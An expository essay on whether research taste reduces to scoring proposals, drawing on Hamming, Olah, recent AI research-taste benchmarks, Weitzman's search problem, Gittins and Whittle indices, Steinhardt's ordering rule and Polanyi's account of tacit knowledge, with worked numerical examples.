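# Can Research Taste Be Split into Separate Rankings of Proposals?

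## What research taste is and what splitting it would mean

Research taste is the judgment that guides open-ended research decisions before their results are known. Researchers use it to choose a problem, pick the next experiment, decide whether an odd measurement deserves a week of attention, and decide when to give up. People usually distinguish it from execution, which means implementing and running a chosen experiment. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, Olah, who studies how neural networks work internally, treats the two as separate skills. He compares execution to a chemist's handling of laboratory glassware and suspects that taste is harder to develop.

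Directing research would be simpler if taste were only a matter of ranking proposals, meaning written descriptions of projects or experiments that someone could carry out. A director would collect proposals, score each one, and back the highest-scoring. Whether that works depends on how much a judge must know beyond what is in the proposal. Writers disagree about this, partly because they use "taste" to refer to different decisions.

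### How researchers use the term

The idea of research taste is older than the phrase. *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986), a talk that draws on thirty years at Bell Laboratories, asks why so few scientists make significant contributions. Part of Hamming's answer was that most scientists spend their time on problems they do not think are important. By his definition, time travel, teleportation and antigravity were not important problems, even though each would guarantee a Nobel Prize, because nobody had a reasonable way to attack them. He said that great scientists keep in mind ten to twenty important problems they lack a way to attack, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them.

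The phrase "research taste" seems to be recent. The earliest use cited in the essay *Two rules for good research taste*, based on a quick search, is a 2009 note by Dah Ming Chiu. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah (2021) defined taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems to work on, and in the interview he added good avenues of attack. Neel Nanda, who also works on interpretability, uses the term far more broadly, to cover every ambiguous decision in a project, such as which anomalies to chase, which experiment would distinguish two hypotheses, and which finding belongs at the centre of the write-up. He counts both gut feeling and explicit reasoning from knowledge of the field as taste, and he thinks taste is mostly learned.

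Within this broad sense, researchers distinguish strategic taste, which means choosing a problem to work on, from tactical taste, which means choosing the next experiment and interpreting its result. A tactical choice often proves right or wrong within hours or days, while a strategic one often takes months or years. Tactical choices also involve more background. A written proposal may contain most of what there is to know about a project that has not started, but halfway through, the team has many results that are not in any proposal. A ranking method could therefore succeed at one kind of decision and fail at the other.

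Benchmarks from 2026 that test AI systems measure different parts of research taste. *IdeaTaste* (2026) counts choosing what to read, which problems to work on and which methods to use as taste, and it tests how well systems write proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) has systems choose between written proposals in AI safety. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) defines taste as judging, before the outcomes are known, which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes picking problems in its definition, but it fixes the problem in advance and measures only how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Taste-Bench, which is built around decision forks, points in a project where two directions are open and later work shows which was better. A system that does well on one of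 these benchmarks may not do well on another, and their similar names make them easy to confuse.

Much of the current interest in splitting the job comes from AI development. AI systems now do a large share of the coding and experimentation at leading laboratories, but according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also describes taste as a human advantage for now. If directing research divides into separate questions, a laboratory could give each question to a bounded tool, which LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* describes as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. No AI system would then need to pursue an open-ended research goal of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and Mindermann (2025) propose a non-agentic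 "Scientist AI", partly as a safer research tool for building more capable AI. If the job does not divide, automating it means building a system that is involved in a whole project from start to finish.

### Four claims about what the judge needs

Suppose a team removes a tenth of the training data for a small language model and is surprised to find that the model gets better at arithmetic. The team can run only one of three follow-up experiments. *Repeat* runs the same comparison again from new random starting points. *Vary* removes other tenths of the data, to see whether it matters which tenth is removed. *Scale* trains a much larger model on the reduced data. Let *p* be the probability that the effect is real. The values below are invented, and their unit is arbitrary.

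| Experiment | Value if the effect is real | Value if it is a fluke | Expected value at *p* = 0.5 | At *p* = 0.9 | At *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vary | 6 | −1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| Scale | 10 | −10 | 0 | 8 | −6 |

**Independent scoring is enough.** On this view, a function *s*(*x*) scores each proposal *x* on its own, and the director does best by choosing the proposal with the highest score. A judge who has only the three descriptions might put *p* at 0.5, which gives scores of 3, 2.5 and 0, so the team runs Repeat. In Olah's first exercise for developing taste, a researcher similarly writes down a list of research ideas and asks a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10. The claim is demanding because whenever *s*(*x*) is greater than *s*(*y*), *x* must beat *y*, whatever other proposals are available and whatever the team has learned since.

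**Proposals must be compared with one another.** Here the value of *x* depends on the set *X* of proposals on the table, so the judge needs *s*(*x* | *X*). Suppose the team has time for two experiments and Repeat would settle whether the effect is real. The team can run Repeat first, then run Scale only if Repeat confirms the effect. The pair is worth 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, although Scale alone scored 0 and a judge scoring proposals one at a time would have rejected it. Proposals can also overlap, as when two people offer to repeat the same run.

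A milder reason to compare proposals is that a judge may see a difference better with two side by side, as a person can tell which of two parcels is heavier without knowing the weight of either. If such comparisons do not form cycles, one can convert them back into one score per proposal, and nothing essential has changed. Baig and colleagues tested models both ways. In one set-up, a model reads two proposals together and gives the probability that each is the better. In the other, it reads and scores each proposal alone, and the researchers check whether the scores reproduce the human preference. A gap between the two results would not by itself show whether the proposals interact or the model just detects finer differences when it has something to compare.

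**Options must be judged given the project's history.** The judge now needs *s*(*x* | *h*), where *h* is a record of what the project has tried and found. Suppose the team logged last month that a different model improved in the same way. That raises *p* to 0.9 and reverses the order to Scale, Vary, Repeat, even though the three proposals are unchanged.

Pan and colleagues formalize this claim for a choice between two directions, *c*₁ and *c*₂. Let *h*ₜ be everything the agent has observed and done up to time *t*. Following a direction to the end produces evidence, such as test results, which a measure *U* converts to a number. Good taste means picking the direction with the higher expected outcome, E[*U* | *h*ₜ, *c*ᵢ], before any of the evidence exists. Hamming's view of important problems has the same structure, with the state of the whole field as the history. In his view, a problem becomes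 worth working on when a way to attack it appears, even though its description hasn't changed.

**No written record is enough, and the judge must have done the work.** Let *H* stand for everything that happened, including what the team saw and handled, and *r* for the written record. According to this claim, two different histories *H* can leave the same record *r* but call for different experiments, and only a person who did the work can tell them apart. In the example, the engineer who watched the surprising run distrusts it. She has seen similar training curves come from faulty data loading, but she cannot point to what bothers her about this one, and she wrote nothing down. Given what she knows, *p* is 0.2, so Repeat is the right choice. Scale, which a reader of the log would pick, has an expected value of −6.

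*Two rules for good research taste* states this position plainly. Its writer, who spent years on Bayesian machine learning before concluding that it would never work, calls taste tacit knowledge, which is Michael Polanyi's idea of knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully state. The essay holds that taste does not pass effectively from one person to another without direct experience, and that this includes the taste behind small daily decisions, such as what to measure and when to give up on an approach. It still offers written rules, such as distrusting a direction that needs a lot of mathematics and has promise instead of impressive results, so the writer thinks that some of taste can be written down.

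The claim also has a weaker and a stronger version, which are easy to confuse. The weaker version requires experience of the field. Olah warns that nobody can have taste without what he calls research intimacy, and recommends helping with someone else's project as a way to get it. A judge with that experience could still read a stranger's log and rank the stranger's options. The stronger version requires experience of the particular project being judged, and only that version rules out having one person make the decisions and another run the experiments.

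Independent scoring, comparison and history-conditioned judgment give the judge progressively more information. A judge can ignore the other proposals and the history, so if independent scores suffice, the other two forms do too. The strong version of the tacit claim denies that any of the three suffices.

### Why the claims need limits

Any way of directing research can be described as ranking if the score can depend on the whole history. Take any rule π that picks an action π(*H*) based on *H*, everything that has happened so far. Define *s*(*x* | *H*) as 1 if *x* is the action π(*H*), and as 0 otherwise. Ranking the options by *s* and taking the top one reproduces π exactly. The construction works equally well for a great scientist and for a director who runs experiments in alphabetical order. It even accommodates the tacit claim, since the engineer's bad feeling is part of *H*. But the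 score doesn't help anyone direct research, because the only way to compute it is to ask the original director what to do.

Independent scoring becomes trivial in a similar way if a proposal can be any length. Each proposal could then include the entire project log, which would make *s*(*x*) equivalent to *s*(*x* | *h*).

The claims regain their content when the judge has to work from a record of limited length. Let *w* be a way of writing records, so that *w*(*H*) is the text the judge receives, and let *x*_w be the option the judge picks after reading it. If *V*(*x*, *H*) is the expected value of option *x* given everything that happened, the average loss from relying on the record is

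L(*w*) = E[ max over *x* of *V*(*x*, *H*) − *V*(*x*_w, *H*) ].

The job splits well if this loss stays small for records that a judge can read. In the example, using the log without the engineer leads to choosing Scale instead of Repeat, a loss of 3 − (−6) = 9. But if a colleague had pressed her to add "the curve looked wrong", there might have been no loss. Her case is therefore evidence only against that particular log. Establishing the tacit claim is much harder, because someone would have to show that no record she could have written would have been enough.

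Some of what informs a researcher's choice also comes from outside the project. Hamming noticed that colleagues who kept their office doors closed got more done from day to day, but after ten years no longer quite knew which problems were worth working on. He said he could not prove that the closed door was the cause. If it was, even a complete project log would lack the passing conversations that help a researcher choose a good problem.

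Who writes the record matters, as well as how long it is. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn divide the work between a Researcher, the model under test, and a Coder, a second model that stays the same in every run. The Researcher describes an experiment in words, and the Coder implements it and writes a report. The Researcher then reads the metrics and the report, but never sees the code. This directly tests whether someone who did not do the hands-on work can choose well. But whoever writes a report also decides what to leave out, and that can take taste too. Hamming cites Darwin, who found that he had to write down every piece of evidence against his beliefs because he would otherwise forget it. If only someone with good taste can write a usable record, dividing the work just moves the need for taste from the judge to the writer.

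Someone must also come up with the options, so a test of ranking alone covers only part of the job. Hamming tells a story, which he could not vouch for, about physicists at Berkeley who had already gathered data that would have revealed nuclear fission, but had not analysed it yet because they were busy building more equipment. A perfect ranking of equipment designs would not have helped them, because analysing the data was not one of the options. In rTaste, Kanke has each AI agent write five experiments of its own before ranking them, so the study can examine both the experiments and their ranking.

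The remaining limit is a shortage of good labels, the answers used to train or check a judge. A real test of a research idea often takes months, and Olah estimates that a researcher gets only a few such results a year. A mentor's rating is easier to get but has errors of its own. Christian Szegedy, in a comment that Olah reprints, recalls that most of his research mistakes came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias. Experts also disagree with one another. Baig and colleagues estimate that AI safety researchers agreed on only 53% of preferences between proposals before discussing them. Each of the new benchmarks works around the shortage of labels differently.

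| Benchmark | Decision | What the judge reads | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE (Baig and colleagues) | Which of two safety proposals is better | The proposals, together or singly | Preferences of experienced researchers |
| rTaste (Kanke) | Which of five small experiments is most worth running, and which will pass a set threshold | A recent paper and the five descriptions; the proposing agent also has its own reading and search | Results of running all five, and ratings by three AI auditors |
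| Taste-Bench (Pan and colleagues) | Which of two directions to take at a fork | The task and the record up to the fork | The direction that turned out better |
| TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn) | Which experiment to run next on a fixed problem | The task, live metrics and the Coder's reports | Computing time needed to match a human expert's score |
| *IdeaTaste* | What to propose next in a field | A snapshot of the literature frozen at 2025 | Closeness to what the same field published in 2026 |

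All of these labels are proxies for the value of the research. Scoring proposals by their closeness to next year's papers, for example, rewards agreement with the crowd and could penalise a good idea that everyone else missed. In *IdeaTaste*, expert reviewers who did not know where the proposals came from gave the lowest marks to AI ideas that no human paper shared, which is some reassurance. Labels based on hindsight have a different weakness, because a sensible choice can turn out badly through poor execution or bad luck. Pan and colleagues guard against this by keeping only forks where AI judges with access to the full record all agree on the better direction. Together with a filter for questions that are too easy, this left 502 of 4,657 candidate forks. The filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it keeps only forks where the better direction is clear in hindsight, and a research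 director also has to decide at forks where it never becomes clear.

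## When independent scores are enough to direct research

Even a research director who had plenty of good labels and knew the cost, odds and payoff of every project would find it hard to choose the order of work. Ten projects can be ordered in more than three million ways, and a good plan changes as results come in. A director could avoid this calculation by giving each project an index, a number computed for that project alone, and always working on the project with the highest index. Economists and operations researchers have worked out when this method gives the best plan, and have found that the right index is often not the obvious one.

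### Weitzman's search problem

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a searcher, Pandora, who faces several closed boxes. Each box costs *c* to open and holds a prize *x*. She knows the probability distribution of each prize, and the prizes are independent. She opens boxes one at a time, stops when she likes, and keeps only the largest prize. One application is research, where a firm might develop several technologies for making the same product but would use only the best.

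The index of a box is its reservation value, *z*. Imagine that Pandora already holds a prize worth *z*. Opening the box helps her only if *x* turns out to be larger, and the reservation value is the point at which the expected improvement exactly covers the cost:

*c* = E[ max(*x* − *z*, 0) ].

Weitzman proved that Pandora does best if she always opens the closed box with the highest *z* next, and stops once her best prize exceeds the *z* of every closed box. (His full formula also discounts for the time a box takes to open.) Since *z* depends only on a box's own cost and prize distribution, each box could have its own judge, who could score it without knowing what the others contain.

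Suppose two projects aim at the same result, so a team will use only the better one. Project A costs 2 and yields 10 with probability 0.5. Project B costs 2 and yields 40 with probability 0.1. Each yields nothing if it fails, so the equation gives *z* = *R* − *c*/*p*, where *R* is the yield from success, *p* is the probability of success and *c* is the cost. The value of *z* is 6 for A and 20 for B, so the team should start with B, even though A has the higher expected net value (3, against 2 for B).

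Working through both orders confirms this. If the team starts with B, it stops when B pays and tries A when B fails, which is worth

−2 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × (−2 + 0.5 × 10) = 4.7.

If it starts with A, it will want to try B whatever happens, because even a payoff of 10 is below B's reservation value. That order is worth

−2 + 0.5 × (−2 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10) + 0.5 × (−2 + 0.1 × 40) = 4.5.

The difference of 0.2 is the cost of A multiplied by the 10% chance that B succeeds and the team can skip A. Starting with A never saves anything. The survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains Weitzman's example in much the same way.

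In that example, a research department can develop a process called alpha, which is cheaper, quicker and less risky, or one called omega, which might yield a great deal but will probably yield nothing. Alone, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega 19.7. Yet starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha 55.9, although Weitzman expected most economists and engineers to start with alpha. A panel that rated each proposal by its value alone would get the order wrong, but here it would lose less than 1%.

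The reservation value *z* does not depend on the size of payoffs below *z*. If a failed B still paid 5, B would be worth more, but its *z* would stay at 20. Weitzman explains that Pandora can always open a box later, so the only reason to open it now is the chance of a prize large enough to end the search. He concluded that projects with a small chance of a large payoff are prime candidates for early investigation.

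Scully and Terenin (2025) show in *The Gittins Index* that another plausible score, the expected improvement over the best result so far minus the cost, also fails. In their example, a searcher already has a prize of 10 and can open two boxes, each at a cost of 1. One has a prize of 14 half the time, and the other has a prize of 18 a fifth of the time. The first box scores higher, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. Yet opening it first gives an expected total of 11.3, while starting with the other gives 11.4, because the searcher can still open the second box if the first disappoints. Reservation values give the right order, with 13 for the box with the prize of 18 and 12 for the box with the prize of 14. Scully and Terenin note that in other cases, scoring by expected improvement can do worse than the best policy by an arbitrarily large amount.

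Weitzman's rule may not select the right projects when the budget covers only some of them. If the team can afford only one project, A is the right choice, since 3 is more than 2. When Pandora may open only some of the boxes, she first has to work out which set to consider, and the reservation values give the right order only within that set. A laboratory that can afford three projects out of ten therefore can't just take the three with the highest scores.

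The rule also assumes that the judge knows the odds. B's score is 40 − 2/*p*, where *p* is its chance of success. The score is 20 if *p* is 10%, drops below A's score at about 6%, and is 0 at 5%. Few researchers could reliably tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance before starting. The theorem shows how to combine estimates of cost, odds and payoff, but someone still has to make those estimates, and making them well may take a good deal of research taste.

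### When one project's result bears on another

Now suppose that A and B both rest on an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, A is certain to yield 10, and B yields 40 with probability 0.2. If it is false, neither yields anything. Taken alone, A still succeeds half the time and B a tenth of the time, and their reservation values are still 6 and 20.

If the team starts with A and it fails, the assumption is false and the team can drop B. If A pays, B's chance of success rises to 0.2 and B is worth trying. This order is worth

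−2 + 0.5 × (−2 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10) = 5.0.

If the team starts with B and it fails, the chance that the assumption is true falls only from 1/2 to 4/9, so A is still worth trying. This order is worth

−2 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × (−2 + 4/9 × 10) = 4.2.

| How the projects are related | Value of trying A first | Value of trying B first |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Both rest on one assumption | 5.0 | 4.2 |

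Starting with A now makes B unnecessary half the time, while starting with B still makes A unnecessary only a tenth of the time.

The team could correctly rescore the remaining project after each result. If A succeeds, B's reservation value rises to 30. If A fails, it falls to −2 and the team stops. If B goes first and fails, A's falls to 5.5 and the team rightly goes on to A. But the team can't rescore until it has a result, and by then the original scores of 6 for A and 20 for B have already led it to start with B, at a loss of 0.8. A's score includes its possible payoff but not what its result would reveal about B. Scully and Terenin describe the same gap in Bayesian optimization, a method for finding the best setting of a system that is expensive to test. They write that rescoring after each test accounts for past correlations but disregards future ones.

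Any score that depends only on a project's own cost, odds and payoff must rank A and B the same way in both versions of the example, but B should go first in one and A in the other, so a cleverer formula would not solve the problem. A judge who read in A's proposal that it tests an important assumption could add a bonus for that. But the right size of the bonus depends on which other projects are available, and it would be zero if B were not one of them.

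Weitzman thought that, other things being equal, it was better to open a box whose prize was highly correlated with the others, but he saw no simple rule for taking this into account except in the simplest cases. According to *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2021), the best policy may depend on every value found so far, and it is unclear whether such a policy can even be written down concisely.

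Some links between projects still allow an index. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, found that reservation values remain optimal under a large class of rules for learning during the search. A reservation value rule is also optimal in *Exploring a Branching Structure* (1994), where projects have several stages and correlated payoffs because they branch from common beginnings. When the rule is not optimal, it can still come with a guarantee. Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023), in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations*, studied a searcher who wants to minimize the total of opening costs and final price. They proved that applying Weitzman's rule to correlated boxes gives a tighter limit than earlier methods on how far this total can exceed the best possible one.

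Oil exploration is a real case in which information matters this much. *Optimal Sequential Exploration* (Brown and Smith, 2013) models a North Sea field with 25 possible drilling sites, where a result at one site changes the odds at others. One site has a negative expected value by itself, but it is cheap to drill and very informative about its neighbours. If the company has little better to do elsewhere, it should start with this site in that part of the field. If it has better alternatives, it should start there with the site that has the highest expected value in the group. Brown and Smith say that researchers choosing among related R&D projects face a similar problem.

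The field has about 10¹⁵ possible states, too many to solve exactly. Brown and Smith therefore grouped the sites into clusters, planned within each cluster, and ranked the clusters by an index as if they were independent. To see how much this lost, they calculated what a company could earn if it worked on each cluster already knowing the results in all the others. No real policy could beat that figure, and with a suitable choice of clusters their method came close to it. For research, this suggests scoring groups of related projects instead of single proposals. However, someone would have to know which projects belong together, and Brown and Smith started from a detailed geological model that experts at an oil company had helped to build.

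### The Gittins index

Pandora opens each box once and learns everything in it. With most research projects, a director learns the value gradually and can leave a project and come back to it later. The standard model for this is the multi-armed bandit, named after a slot machine with several levers. Each project has a state. When the director works for one period on a project in state *x*, the project produces a reward *r*(*x*) and moves at random to a new state. Each period of delay multiplies the value of a future reward by a factor β between 0 and 1.

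John Gittins and D. M. Jones showed in 1974 that an index solves this problem. It is

*G*(*x*) = max over τ of E[ Σ β^*t* *r*(*x*ₜ) ] / E[ Σ β^*t* ],

where both sums run from *t* = 0 to τ − 1, *x*₀ is the current state *x*, and τ is a rule for when to stop working on the project, given its results so far. The director must work for at least one period. In words, the index is the best average reward per period that the project can offer if the director chooses well when to leave it. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, define it equivalently by imagining a director who can give up the project for good in return for a lump sum. The index corresponds to the smallest sum that would make giving up at once as good as carrying on, and multiplying that sum by 1 − β converts it to the average per period.

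Working on the project with the highest index is the best policy under four conditions:

- The projects are independent.
- The director works on exactly one at a time.
- A project stays exactly as it is while nobody works on it.
- The discount factor is the same in every period, and there is no final deadline.

Scully and Terenin give a version that also allows β = 1 (no discounting) if every project eventually ends. Weitzman's problem is a special case of this version.

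One kind of project from Banks and Sundaram's proof shows how the index works. The project pays *x* in its first month. After that it turns out to be either sound, with probability *x*, and pays 1 every month, or worthless, and pays 0. The best plan is to try it for a month and leave if it is worthless, which gives an index of *x*/(1 − β(1 − *x*)). With *x* = 0.2 and β = 0.9, the index is 0.71. A director who already has a safe project paying 0.7 a month should give the new one a month's trial, even though it pays only 0.2 at first. The discounted total is 7.04 with the trial and 7.00 without it.

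After the month, the new project's index is either 1 or 0. The director continues with it if the index is 1 and returns to the safe project, whose index is 0.7, if it is 0. The same rule covers starting, continuing and abandoning projects. A director drops a project when its results, such as a run of failures, push its index below that of the best alternative, and returns to it if the alternative's index later falls below its own.

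A judge scoring a project by its Gittins index can therefore ignore all the other projects, but has to know the project's current state, which includes everything learned so far that bears on its future. A judge who reread only the original proposal each month would keep giving the new project 0.71, whether it had proved sound or worthless. In terms of the four claims about what a judge needs, the index is independent of the other options and conditioned on the project's own history.

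Laboratories may behave somewhat like this without computing anything. *Exploit or Explore?*, an empirical study of how scientific laboratories allocate resources, found that they considered the value of acquiring information. In simulations where the laboratories did not explore, their output and citations fell substantially. This is evidence that researchers value exploration, but they could do so either by scoring projects separately or by comparing them with one another.

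### Which conditions research breaks

Planning research was part of Gittins's motivation, but *Gittins‐index heuristics for research planning* (Glazebrook and Owen, 1995) notes that research often doesn't fit his original model. Some tasks must come before others, one task can influence another, and a project can succeed without completing every task. Glazebrook and Owen built three classes of model with these features and found that rules based on the index still performed very well. Their tests were mathematical and computational, so this result assumes that the model of the project is correct.

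**Switching costs.** Returning to a project usually takes effort, since a researcher has to set up equipment again or remember where things stood. Banks and Sundaram proved that no index is optimal in general when there is a switching cost, even if that cost is constant and the index can depend on which project the director is working on.

Their proof uses two projects of the kind described above, with β = 0.5 and a switching cost of 0.5. The current project has *x* of about 0.18 and the rival has *x* = 0.54. Any index that gave the right answer in comparisons with safe projects would have to score the current project 0.300 and the rival 0.302, so the director would switch. But switching at once is worth 0.580, while staying and switching only if the current project proves worthless is worth about 0.592. The rival's score includes the value of being able to go back if it fails. That option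 is useful when the current project is safe, but here going back would cost 0.5 for an expected payoff of only about 0.35. The rival's value therefore depends on which project the director would be leaving.

Weitzman's opening cost causes no such trouble because Pandora pays it only once. Similarly, an index can still work if a researcher must learn a new technique before starting a project, but not if they must relearn it after every interruption. Even when switching has a cost, indices can partly determine the best policy. *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* describes a method that gives each project two of them, one for continuing it and one for switching to it.

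**Projects that change while idle.** A stalled project can become easier because someone else publishes the missing method, or lose its value because a competitor finishes first. Hamming's list of important problems waiting for a way to attack them consists of such projects. Operations researchers call them restless bandits. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) reviews the work on them, which began with a paper by Peter Whittle in the 1980s. Whittle imagined a director who receives a subsidy for each period a project is idle. The project's index is the subsidy at which working on it and leaving it idle are equally good. If idle projects stay the same, this is the Gittins index. Projects that change while idle can still each have their own score.

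For restless projects, however, choosing the highest score is generally only a good guess. The index exists only if raising the subsidy never makes working best in a state where resting was best. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard even if the projects change in perfectly predictable ways, so nobody expects a fast general method. Whittle conjectured that his rule would become nearly optimal with many projects. In *On an index policy for restless bandits*, Weber and Weiss (1990) showed that when a director works on *m* of *n* projects and both numbers grow in proportion, the best achievable reward per project approaches the reward under the looser constraint Whittle had used to derive his index. A large funding agency is closer to that limit than a researcher with three projects.

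The Gittins index also assumes there is only one way to work on each project. Suppose the team has another result worth α, and could adopt A's method without testing it for an expected payoff of 5. Testing A first costs 2 but lets the team fall back on the other result if A fails, so testing is worth 3 + 0.5α. Adopting A untested is best if α is below 4, testing A is best if α is between 4 and 6, and leaving A alone is best if α is above 6. The team therefore can't choose among these options from a score for A alone, because the best choice depends on what else it has.

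Scully and Terenin report that finding the best policy is NP-hard, and so probably intractable for large problems, even when the only choice is whether to inspect a box before taking it. An index is still optimal if one way of working on a project is best no matter how good the alternatives are, which Brown and Smith call the Whittle condition. Research often violates this condition, since whether a quick pilot study or a full experiment is better may depend on the situation. But using an index anyway may lose little. In a version of the North Sea model with independent clusters, Brown and Smith fixed a single plan for each cluster and used an index to choose between clusters, and the result was within 0.19% of the best possible.

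Scoring projects separately can undervalue complementary ones. Suppose two components each cost 2 and work with probability 0.5, and are worth 20 together but nothing separately. A judge who scored either component alone would reject it because it costs 2 and has no value on its own. But building one, then building the other only if the first works, has an expected value of −2 + 0.5 × (−2 + 0.5 × 20) = 2. Scoring the pair as a single project solves this, but again requires someone to notice that the components belong together.

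Independent scores can still work when a searcher needs several results. According to Scully and Terenin, without discounting, the index stays optimal when the searcher must finish any *k* projects instead of one. It also works for some problems that restrict which items can be combined, if picking the best permitted item at each step would be optimal if all the values were known. Complementary projects do not fit this pattern, because the value of one depends on having the other.

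**New projects.** Whittle (1981) proved in *Arm-Acquiring Bandits* that the Gittins index remains optimal when new projects continually appear. A director can therefore score each project when it arrives, without holding back effort for better ones that might come later. Scully and Terenin explain that the result holds if new projects appear at a constant average rate regardless of what has come before, but can fail if they arrive in an arbitrary pattern.

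Work on one project can also create others, as when an experiment leads to three follow-ups. *Branching bandit processes* (1988) shows that ranking project types by an index is still optimal when each period of work on a project can produce new projects of various types. A project's score then has to include the value of the work it may lead to, so an experiment with no direct payoff could rank first because it tends to open up new lines of research. Unlike A in the linked version of A and B, a project in a branching process can add new projects but doesn't change the prospects of existing ones.

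### Steinhardt's rule for ordering a project's parts

Researchers also face the ordering problem inside a single project. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Steinhardt (2018) considers a project whose parts must all succeed, such as a proof that needs several intermediate results. He used to start with the easiest part, but often found an obstacle in the hard part that made the earlier work useless. He recommends starting with the parts that give the most information per unit of time, and gives two ways to calculate this rate.

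One way to decide which part of a project to do first is to compare the expected time saved by each order, assuming that a failure shows only at the end of a part. In one example, an easy part takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard part takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. Doing the easy part first has a 10% chance of saving four hours, or 24 minutes on average. Doing the hard part first has a 60% chance of saving 30 minutes, or 18 minutes on average, so the easy part should go first.

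One can find the best order by sorting the parts, although Steinhardt thought this calculation would quickly become intractable because *K* parts can go in *K*! different orders. Suppose parts *i* and *j* are adjacent in the plan, take times *Tᵢ* and *Tⱼ*, and succeed with probabilities *pᵢ* and *pⱼ*. The expected time for the pair is *Tᵢ* + *pᵢTⱼ* if *i* goes first and *Tⱼ* + *pⱼTᵢ* if *j* does. So *i* should go first whenever (1 − *pᵢ*)/*Tᵢ* is larger than (1 − *pⱼ*)/*Tⱼ*, and the best order runs from the highest ratio to the lowest. Weitzman noted in 1979 that finding the least costly sequence of tests has essentially the same structure as a special case of his own problem.

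Steinhardt's other method assumes that failures appear at a constant rate throughout a part. The score is then −ln(*p*)/*T*, which is about 0.0035 per minute for the easy part and 0.0038 for the hard one, so the hard part should now go first. Each score is calculated from one part alone, and the two methods give different orders only because they rest on different assumptions about when a failure appears. A researcher who knows that a flaw in the hard part would probably appear within the first hour has a reason to start there, but the time and the odds alone don't include that information.

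Each method is correct under its own assumption if the parts are independent and the researcher finishes one before starting another. But the score also depends on how the parts fit together. For example, two parts might take equally long, but one has a 90% chance of success and the other 40%. If both must succeed, the 40% part should go first, because it is more likely to show that the project is impossible. If they are two routes to the same result, Weitzman's rule puts the 90% part first. A judge could score each part without looking at the other, but would first need to know whether the project requires both parts or only one.

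Steinhardt's evidence is his own experience. He made little progress for over a year. After adopting this approach, he finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes also helped. He admits that the probabilities in his examples are made up and that nobody can estimate them well in practice. He sorts chances of success into rough categories and, with practice, predicts the length of tasks to within about 30%.

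Much of the essay's advice falls outside the conditions for an index. The essay suggests running a quick check on every part before completing any of them, which means each part can be worked on in more than one way. It also discusses writing software tools that speed up later tasks, so work on one task changes how long others take. Finally, it says that the steps of a project usually depend on one another. In a proof, for example, a weak result at one step can make the next step harder.

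Steinhardt most stresses the dependence between failures. He once spent months trying different approaches to a problem before realising that they were all failing for the same reason, though he had enough data to see this within a couple of weeks. Scoring each approach separately would treat their chances of success as independent. He now asks why each attempt failed and tries to rule out a whole family of approaches at once. He estimates that sorting tasks by failure rate should make a researcher two to three times as efficient, and thinks that getting information about each task early can increase efficiency much further.

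## The argument that research judgment is tacit

An index is of little use unless someone can estimate a project's odds well. Several philosophers and sociologists of science hold that this kind of skill is tacit.

"Tacit" can mean three things here. A judgment is *unstated* if the judge can't explain how she reaches it, but a laboratory can still use her scores. It is *unpredictable* if no outsider or model can anticipate it, or do as well, from the same information. The laboratory then can't replace her with a formula, but it can still send her proposals to score. A judgment is *inseparable* if only a person who does the work can make it. Only this kind prevents the laboratory from having one person choose the research and another do it.

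### Polanyi on finding a good problem

Michael Polanyi was a physical chemist before he turned to philosophy, and his best-known book on tacit knowledge is *Personal Knowledge* (1958). In *Problem Solving* (Polanyi, 1957), he wrote that seeing a good problem is itself a discovery. The researcher has to sense something hidden but within reach, weigh its difficulty against the team's ability, and guess whether the solution would be worth the talent, labour and money. A good proposal for one team can therefore be a bad one for another. Polanyi also wrote that a researcher must compare several suggestions and pick the most promising, and that people can do this fairly reliably. But he denied that anyone could arrive at a discovery by following rules.

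Polanyi argued that a discoverer crosses a "logical gap" between existing knowledge and the new result. In his view, a procedure with definite rules, like a sum in arithmetic, never crosses such a gap, because anyone can retrace and repeat it. This is largely a matter of definition, since a chess program that tries every move has still solved the problem, even if it has made no discovery in Polanyi's sense. He added that systematic methods are usually too laborious, and cited Alan Turing's count of almost 21 trillion arrangements for a common sliding puzzle. A computer that checks a billion arrangements a second would finish in under six hours. But faster search alone does not answer his argument, because research problems don't come with a complete list of moves.

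Polanyi gave another argument in *The Tacit Dimension*, in a passage that the blog post *more Meno* reprints. It starts from a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*. People who know what they are looking for have no problem to solve, and people who don't know can't expect to find it. Since people do solve problems, Polanyi concluded that they must know things they cannot tell. Bradie (1974) replied in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* that one can escape the puzzle without tacit knowledge. For example, a searcher can know what a solution must do without knowing the solution, just as anyone can say what a factor of 8,051 is before finding 83 and 97. This helps less with choosing a problem, because researchers have no such test for whether a question will be worth asking.

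In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) used perception as a model to explain how tacit knowledge works. A person has focal awareness of the thing she attends to and subsidiary awareness of the clues she relies on to see it. She can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say which features she used. Polanyi thought that scientists sense a promising line of inquiry in much the same way.

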